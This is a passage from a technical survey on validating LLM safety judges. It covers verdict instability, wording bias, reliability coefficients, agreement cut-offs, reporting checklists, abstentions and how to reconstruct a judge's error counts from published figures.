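All those runs used a temperature of zero, which makes a model choose its most likely output. Judges can be much less stable with random sampling. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open-weight models three times each on SummaC, where the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source.

| Judge | Alpha across three runs | Balanced accuracy, single run | Majority of three runs | No sampling |
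|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

A majority vote over three runs improved every judge by one to three points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that switching off sampling hurts accuracy, but the evidence is weak because the losses were 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger than the typical variation between single runs.

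Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical verdicts. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that between 0% and 5.7% of verdicts changed on a rerun, with the most changes for GPT-4 Turbo. They attribute this partly to servers that group requests differently each time, which slightly alters the calculation and can change a close verdict. The changes mostly cancelled out, and the overall rate at which one model beat another moved by less than one percentage point, but this doesn't help an evaluator who relies on individual verdicts.

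The tested model's answers vary as well, and judge errors can make them look more variable than they are. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to Llama 3.1 8B under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. A judge classified each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. With one judge, 32% of prompts received different verdicts across the 20 runs, and with another, 27% did. But if a judge made random errors on just 2% of answers, a third of the prompts would have at least one wrong verdict among their 20, even if the model always refused. The finding that 14% of prompts were substantially unstable is stronger evidence that the model's answers vary, because occasional judge errors couldn't produce it.

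### Sensitivity to wording

Rerunning a judge on identical text can't show whether features unrelated to harm affect its verdicts. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested this by pairing each answer with a copy that was identical except that it began with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond. A good judge should have rated the two equally safe, but GPT-4 Turbo nearly always rated the apologetic copy safer. Nine of the 11 judges, including GPT-4 Turbo, tended to favor the apologetic copy, Command R strongly favored the original, and only Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

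The effect was smaller but still important when judges compared answers from two different models. Adding the apology to all of one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points. These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may be more robust.

Validation against human labels can easily miss this weakness. Safe answers are often refusals that begin with an apology, so a judge that only looks for apologies will agree with people on most of them, but it will fail when a tested model apologises and then complies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges with higher human agreement weren't necessarily more robust. A panel of three judges, chosen partly for their opposing biases, was less sensitive than most single judges but still reacted to apologies and to the order of the answers.

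*Style Over Substance* (2026) reports a similar test with judges that label one answer at a time. Wrapping the same answers in the same new wording changed 19.9% of one judge's verdicts, but only 0.4% to 3.5% of others'. Telling that judge to ignore tone and disclaimers and grade only usable harmful content cut the 19.9% to 1.7%. Two people then checked 100 changed verdicts and confirmed 90 as judge errors. About half of the 100 came from a simple keyword search, so the 90% only partly reflects errors by language models.

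The wording of a judge's instructions can also change its verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) rewrote safety policies without changing their meaning and counted how many verdicts changed. Depending on the judge, 18% to 43% of the changes were on clear cases and unjustified. The paper treats these figures as upper bounds because one type of rewrite moved an exception to the front of the policy, which may have changed the policy's emphasis. In one case, an AI agent had correctly refused an illegal request. The judge called the refusal unsafe under the original policy and in three reruns, which would have made the wrong verdict look reliable. It then called the refusal safe when an irrelevant exception came first in the policy.

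An evaluator can run the same kind of test on a few hundred answers by adding apologies to harmful ones, adding alarming words to refusals, and paraphrasing the judge's instructions. The first two edits need no new human labels as long as they don't change the content of the answers.

### Reliability coefficients from test theory

Some evaluators borrow reliability statistics from educational testing, which have the attraction of needing no human labels. One of these is KR-20, which measures whether the questions in an exam rank students consistently. For a judge that checks each answer against K yes-or-no criteria, the formula is

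KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × [1 − sum of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / variance of the total scores],

where pⱼ is the share of answers that meet criterion j. A judge's errors affect these quantities, but so does the set of answers, and the formula can't separate the two.

Zhu demonstrated this with Claude Haiku 4.5, which checked short science answers against ten criteria each. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would also have scored 0.52, so that figure can't be taken as the judge's reliability.

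The near-match in KR-20 was partly luck. Random errors at the judge's measured rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47. The judge's actual errors clustered within answers, which raised it back up. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when the answers were all of similar quality to 0.68 when their quality varied widely. A judge with twice the error rate of another could therefore get almost the same KR-20 on a more varied set of answers.

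Two related statistics, the dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy, depend heavily on the answers and criteria, even though they look like measures of a judge's accuracy. When an answer had to meet five criteria to pass, the judge made the right pass-or-fail decision 92.8% of the time. It scored 0.60 on the dependability index, where a perfect judge would have scored 0.54, and 0.81 on Livingston–Lewis accuracy, where a perfect judge would have scored 0.78. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates whether the result would hold up with a different sample of criteria, which is useful when designing a checklist.

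Zhu suggests also calculating any such coefficient on the reference labels to see what an error-free judge would score. Without reference labels, an evaluator can vary the judge's instructions and measure how much its verdicts change, though this shows only how stable the judge is.

### Verbal bands and cut-offs

Many papers translate kappa into words with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". Landis and Koch offered the scale to help discuss an example about multiple sclerosis diagnoses, and acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary.

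The usual cut-offs for alpha come from content analysis. For a 1969 study of television violence, Krippendorff and colleagues decided to rely on variables with a reliability above 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. The rule was sensible for deciding which of their own variables to report, but nobody derived it from the consequences of errors in other settings.

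Neither scale works across different prevalences. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the judge in the running example has "substantial" agreement when 5% of answers are harmful, "moderate" at 2%, "fair" at 1% and "slight" at 0.1%. Its alpha passes the 0.667 cut-off at a prevalence of 20% and just misses it at 5%. To reach an alpha of 0.80 while catching 80% of harmful answers, a judge could wrongly flag at most about 0.9% of harmless answers at a prevalence of 5%, and about 0.2% at a prevalence of 1%.

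The bands are even less suitable for AC1. In the running example, the judge that passes everything scores 0.947 on AC1, which the bands label "almost perfect". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using the bands for AC1. It also notes that no coefficient is directly connected to clinical usefulness, because the same level of agreement can be enough in one setting and too little in another.

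Bands also hide sampling error. The interval for the running example's kappa, 0.54 to 0.75, includes values in both the "moderate" and "substantial" bands. Zapf and colleagues point out that claiming substantial agreement with 95% confidence requires the lower end of the interval to be above 0.6.

It is better to work out the threshold from the decision. Suppose a team uses the judge to screen 20,000 answers a week, about 1% of which are harmful. Staff can read 1,200 flagged answers, and the team wants to catch at least 70% of the harmful ones. If the judge is as accurate on these answers as in the running example, the workload is acceptable, because even at the lower end of the specificity interval the judge would flag only about 1,100 answers. But the sensitivity interval starts at 0.67, so the team can't be confident that the judge would catch 70% of harmful answers. To rule out a sensitivity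 below 0.70, the team would need about 85 harmful answers in the validation sample, instead of 50, assuming the judge still caught 80% of them.

A team that only wants to know which of two models is safer needs a different threshold. If the models' harm rates differ by 2 percentage points, their flag rates under this judge differ by only about 1.5 points. The team then has to show that the judge's specificity differs by much less than 1.5 points between the models, and it cannot show that from kappa, however high.

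## What to put in the report

A validation report should let readers recalculate the judge's error rates and apply them to the harm rate. Few papers give enough information for this, and the published checklists leave out several details that matter when harm is rare. The most useful entries are the four counts that compare the judge's verdicts with people's and a description of how the evaluator chose the answers.

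### Current practice

Rao and Callison-Burch audited how 24 papers on model judges report agreement with people. Authors mostly matched the metric to the type of output, using rank correlations for graded scores, and agreement, F1 or kappa for yes-or-no verdicts and choices between two answers. They treated ties, invalid outputs and abstentions (cases where the judge gives no verdict) in many different ways, and almost never explained why.

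The audit includes few judges like those in safety evaluations. Eleven of the papers mainly concern graded scores, seven concern choices between answers, and only three concern yes-or-no verdicts. None is mainly about harm. The audit also gives little support to Rao and Callison-Burch's warning against reporting several equivalent correlations for yes-or-no labels, because the audited papers that report several correlations do so for graded scores, where the correlations can differ.

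Recent safety papers often report agreement and kappa without the counts. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested whether models give out more harmful information when they can read retrieved documents. A judge, Claude Opus 4.7, decided whether each answer contained the harmful information the question asked for. Two people each labelled 100 answers. They agreed with the judge on 96% and 95% of them, with kappas of 0.92 and 0.90, and with each other on 97%. These are good results with a proper human baseline, but the paper doesn't report how many of the judge's errors were misses.

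That omission leaves a wide range of possible results. An agreement of 95% and a kappa of 0.90 imply a chance agreement of 50%, which fits a sample with equal numbers of positive and negative verdicts. Over the whole benchmark, the judge gave a positive verdict on 24% of answers. The corrected figure would be about 22% if all five of its disagreements with the second person were false alarms, and about 32% if all five were misses.

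Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report much more in *MUSE*, a platform for attacking models that accept images and sound. Their judge gives each answer one of five labels, from full compliance with a harmful request to no usable response. They deliberately sampled many compliant answers, then weighted the results to match the mix of judge verdicts in the full data. For full compliance versus all other labels, the weighted agreement was 98% and kappa was 0.67.

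However, they didn't weight the judge's sensitivity to full compliance, so verification bias inflates the 0.94 they report. In the sample, the judge caught 29 of 31 compliant answers and wrongly flagged 21 others. The weighted agreement and kappa, together with the precision of 0.58, imply a sensitivity of about 0.82, though that estimate rests on only two misses.

Reporting the judge's errors can also let readers test a paper's main result. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports that a new training method lowered the average harm rate on three benchmarks from 23.5% to 9.9%. In the validation described earlier, people found 13 harmful answers among 100 that the judge had passed, and one harmless answer among 100 that it had flagged. If those error rates apply to both methods, the harm rates are about 33% and 22%, so the new method reduces harm by about a third instead of more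 than half. This correction is rough, because the safer model's passed answers probably include a smaller share of harmful ones. Separate error counts for each training method would let readers correct the harm rates more accurately.

### What the checklists cover

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend eleven practices for reporting agreement. Norman and colleagues propose a five-step Minimum Viable Validation Protocol designed for judges that choose between two answers.

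| Subject | Rao and Callison-Burch | Norman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance-corrected coefficient | Kappa alongside accuracy | Kappa or alpha as the main figure |
| Judge's errors | Four counts, or at least precision and recall | – |
| Type of output, and level at which results are pooled | State both | – |
| Abstentions, ties and invalid outputs | State their treatment and frequency | – |
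| Labels that never vary | Give the counts and mark the coefficient as not applicable | – |
| Repeated runs | – | At least three |
| Bias | – | Swap the order of the answers |
| Other data | – | At least two benchmarks |

Both recommend a chance-corrected coefficient, but Rao and Callison-Burch also recommend reporting the counts, because kappa doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. A judge that caught 40 of 70 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 10 harmless ones would have a kappa of 0.65, the same as the judge in the running example.

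When harm is rare, a report needs more than precision and recall (sensitivity), the minimum that Rao and Callison-Burch accept. Without the prevalence, a reader can't work out the specificity from these two, and specificity has the greatest effect on the corrected harm rate when that rate is low.

Norman and colleagues' protocol needs adapting for a judge that reads one answer at a time, because there is no answer order to swap. The nearest equivalent is the earlier test that adds apologies and alarming words. Similarly, a second tested model is more relevant than a second preference benchmark.

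Fiedler offers a third checklist, better suited to safety evaluations. Authors should state what they are estimating, whether they have corrected the estimate, and whether the human labels come from the tested model or another one. They should report sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J with intervals, and the difference in J when they compare models. They should explain which sources of randomness the intervals include. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* likewise recommends intervals that reflect uncertainty in both the judge's verdicts and the human-labelled sample.

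The checklists conflict with some other recommendations. Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy to kappa, while *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead of kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed. With two labels, PABAK and AC1 both closely track observed agreement, so reporting all three gives readers almost the same information three times. Authors who publish the four counts let readers calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

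The eleven practices and the five steps omit sampling weights, confidence intervals and a human baseline, although Rao and Callison-Burch discuss intervals elsewhere in their paper. James fills part of this gap by recommending intervals, a description of the labellers and their training, and an analysis of disagreement by class and subgroup.

It also helps to report the score of a judge that always gives the same verdict. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) includes this score for a 54-item pilot. On safety risk, the judge agreed with the author's labels 72.2% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 79.6%. The judge matched none of the 11 labels that indicated a risk. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) goes further and recommends reporting the best score a deliberately limited predictor can reach, as well as how the authors obtained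 each validation label.

### Answers that the judge does not label

A judge may refuse to assess a dangerous answer, or return output the evaluator's software can't read. Suppose the judge in the running example gives no verdict on 20 of the 1,000 answers: 12 harmful ones it would have flagged and 8 harmless ones it would have passed. It then flags 28 harmful and 30 harmless answers, and passes 10 harmful and 912 harmless ones.

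| Treatment of the 20 abstentions | Observed agreement | Kappa | Harmful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 95.9% | 0.56 | 28 of 38 (74%) |
| Counted as harmless | 94.8% | 0.49 | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Kept as a third label | 94.0% | 0.50 | 28 of 50 (56%), with 12 more unlabelled |

Excluding abstentions measures how well the judge does on the answers it labels. Counting them as harmless measures how well the whole system works if it treats unlabelled answers as safe. Keeping abstention as a third label shows how often the judge reaches the right verdict and how many answers remain for someone else to read. A system that blocks every unlabelled answer needs a separate calculation that counts abstentions as harmful. Such a system would stop 40 of the 50 harmful answers and wrongly block 38 harmless ones.

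Excluding the unlabelled answers also changes the harm rate that the evaluator is estimating. The rate is 3.9% among the 980 labelled answers instead of 5%, and correcting for the judge's errors doesn't remove this difference. Unless someone reads the other 20 answers, the evaluator can only say that the harm rate for all 1,000 is between 3.8% and 5.8%.

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting accuracy on the labelled answers together with coverage, the share of answers that the judge labels. They point out that a kappa of 0.7 with 40% abstentions isn't comparable to the same kappa with 5%. If abstention is counted as a third label, an evaluator who considers it less serious than a wrong verdict should use a weighted kappa and publish the weights.

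In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the judge returned nothing for 5% of 6,920 answers, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted these as negative. This matters most for models that had read random, harmless documents, because the judge gave positive verdicts on only 0.3% to 3.2% of their answers. If the empty outputs were spread evenly, they outnumbered the positive verdicts for those models.

The best remedy is for people to read the answers the judge left unlabelled, or a random sample of them. Wang and colleagues checked 30 answers that a content filter had stopped their judge from assessing, and all were refusals or unusable responses. This is reassuring, but with only 30 answers, the true share of harmful ones could still be as high as about 11%.

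Human labellers abstain too. Rao and Callison-Burch note that a person typically abstains because the criterion is ambiguous, whereas a judge typically does so because it lacks evidence. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark of mental health conversations, let two experts give a neutral verdict and excluded the answers they marked neutral from the comparison with the judge. This left 90 or 91 answers for each expert and 86 for their consensus. Agreement with the judge ranged from 77.9% to 86.8% and kappa from 0.33 to 0.39. If the experts were neutral mainly on borderline answers, these figures come from an easier set than the one the judge has to label.

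### A model report for the running example

The report below adds invented details to the running example. The 1,000 answers are a random sample with one answer per prompt. The person who supplied the reference labels did not see the judge's verdicts. A second person labelled the same answers independently. Both people called 42 answers harmful, the first alone called another 8 harmful, and the second alone called another 12 harmful. The judge also labelled another 20,000 answers from the same model and flagged 8% of those it gave a verdict on.

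| Entry | Result | What it allows a reader to calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Four counts | 40 harmful answers flagged and 10 passed; 30 harmless answers flagged and 920 passed | Any two-rater coefficient, and the agreement of a judge that passes everything (95%) |
| Sampling | Random, all weights equal, one answer per prompt | Estimates for the whole evaluation, with valid intervals |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 (0.67 to 0.89) | An upper limit on another model's harm rate, if the judge is equally sensitive to its harmful answers |
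| Specificity | 0.97 (0.96 to 0.98) | With sensitivity, another model's corrected harm rate, if both error rates carry over |
| Kappa between judge and first person | 0.65 (0.54 to 0.75) | A comparison with the human baseline |
| Kappa between the two people | 0.80 | Whether the judge matches the first person as well as another person does |
| Abstentions | None in the sample; 60 of the 20,000 (0.3%) | The largest error that unlabelled answers could cause, about 0.3 percentage points |
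| Results by language | English: 39 of 42 harmful answers flagged, 27 of 858 harmless. Hindi: 1 of 8 and 3 of 92 | Error rates for a different mix of languages |
| Corrected harm rate | 5.5% (4.5% to 6.6%), using PPI++ | A comparison with a safety limit or another model's corrected rate |

If the evaluator sampled answers by verdict, the sampling entry should list each group's chance of selection, such as 1 for flagged answers and 0.1 for passed ones. The report should give each group's raw counts alongside the weighted table, because ten missed answers in that table may be one missed answer in the sample, counted ten times.

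The two kappas are comparable because both measure agreement with the first person on the same answers. They show that the judge agrees with that person less than a second person does.

The results by language let a reader predict where the judge will fail. In an evaluation with equal numbers of harmful answers in English and Hindi, the judge's sensitivity would be about 0.53 instead of 0.80. A breakdown by label is also useful when a judge has more than two labels. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), automated labels matched one person's labels on 72 of 105 answers, with a kappa of 0.56. They matched on 35 of the 38 answers that the person labelled as compliance but only 5 of the 27 labelled as safe help, so any conclusion about safe help from the automated labels would be very weak.

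The report should also give the judge's exact model version, full instructions, settings and any cutoff, along with the guidelines for human labellers. Readers need these details to tell whether a later evaluation used the same judge. If the authors can release the verdict, human labels, prompt identifier and sampling weight for each answer, readers can also recalculate the intervals and compare two judges on the same answers.

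### Reading an incomplete report

If a paper reports agreement only as "96% agreement" or "kappa 0.65", the rest of the paper determines how much more a reader can work out. The table assumes a random sample of 1,000 answers.

| Reported figures | What a reader can recover |
|---|---|
| 96% agreement | 40 disagreements, but not their direction |
| 96% agreement and 5% prevalence | Sensitivity between 0.20 and 1, specificity between 0.96 and 1, kappa between 0.32 and 0.69 |
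| 96% agreement, 5% prevalence and 7% flagged | All four counts |
| Kappa of 0.65 | Neither error rate |
| Kappa of 0.65 and 96% agreement | An average flag rate of about 6%, and positive agreement of about 0.67 |

The last row comes from solving kappa's formula for chance agreement, which is (0.96 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.886. If the judge and the people flag answers about equally often, this value implies that each flags about 6% of them (or 94%, if harmful is the common label). Because the published figures are rounded, the average rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 7%.

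A reader can work through an incomplete report in this order:

1. Find out how the authors chose the answers. If they sampled by verdict or balanced the classes, their unweighted figures don't describe the whole evaluation.
2. Compare the agreement with the share of the commoner label, which is what a constant judge would score.
3. Look for the number of answers N, the agreement A, the prevalence p and the judge's flag rate q. The number of misses is N × (1 − A − q + p) / 2, and the number of false alarms is N × (1 − A + q − p) / 2. In the running example, these give 10 and 30.
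4. If one of these figures is missing, calculate the results for the two extremes, in which all the errors are misses or all are false alarms. Check whether the paper's conclusion holds in both cases.
5. Ask the authors for the four counts in each sampling group, the chance of selection, the number of abstentions, the number of prompts and the agreement between people.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, report enough for the third step, although their models classified research papers instead of harmful answers. Two models judged whether safety or ethics was an important aim of each paper. They agreed on 85% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.46, and the main model answered yes for 77% of the papers. These figures imply that the second model answered yes for about 91%, so nearly all the disagreements were papers for which only the second model answered yes. The reported AC1 of 0.79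 follows from the same figures.

Reconstruction can also reveal mislabelled statistics. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of how the time frame and language of a request affect safety, compares a judge with human labels on 270 answers. It reports 234 matches, a precision of 94.4%, a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%, which it interprets as missing one violation in ten. But the 26 missed answers are 9.6% of all 270 answers, not of the harmful ones. The counts that best fit the published figures are these:

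| | Judge flags | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference label: harmful | 167 | 26 |
| Reference label: harmless | 10 | 67 |

The judge therefore missed about 13% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. Kappa for this table is 0.692, the same value the paper gives for agreement between its two human experts. This may be a coincidence, or the published figure may be the judge's agreement with people, in which case the paper has no human baseline.

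The paper also concludes that its attack success rates are lower bounds, because the judge missed more harmful answers than it wrongly flagged harmless ones. That conclusion holds for this sample, where 71% of the answers were harmful. With the same error rates, the judge would overstate any harm rate below about 49%. For a model with a harm rate of 20%, it would flag about 28% of answers.
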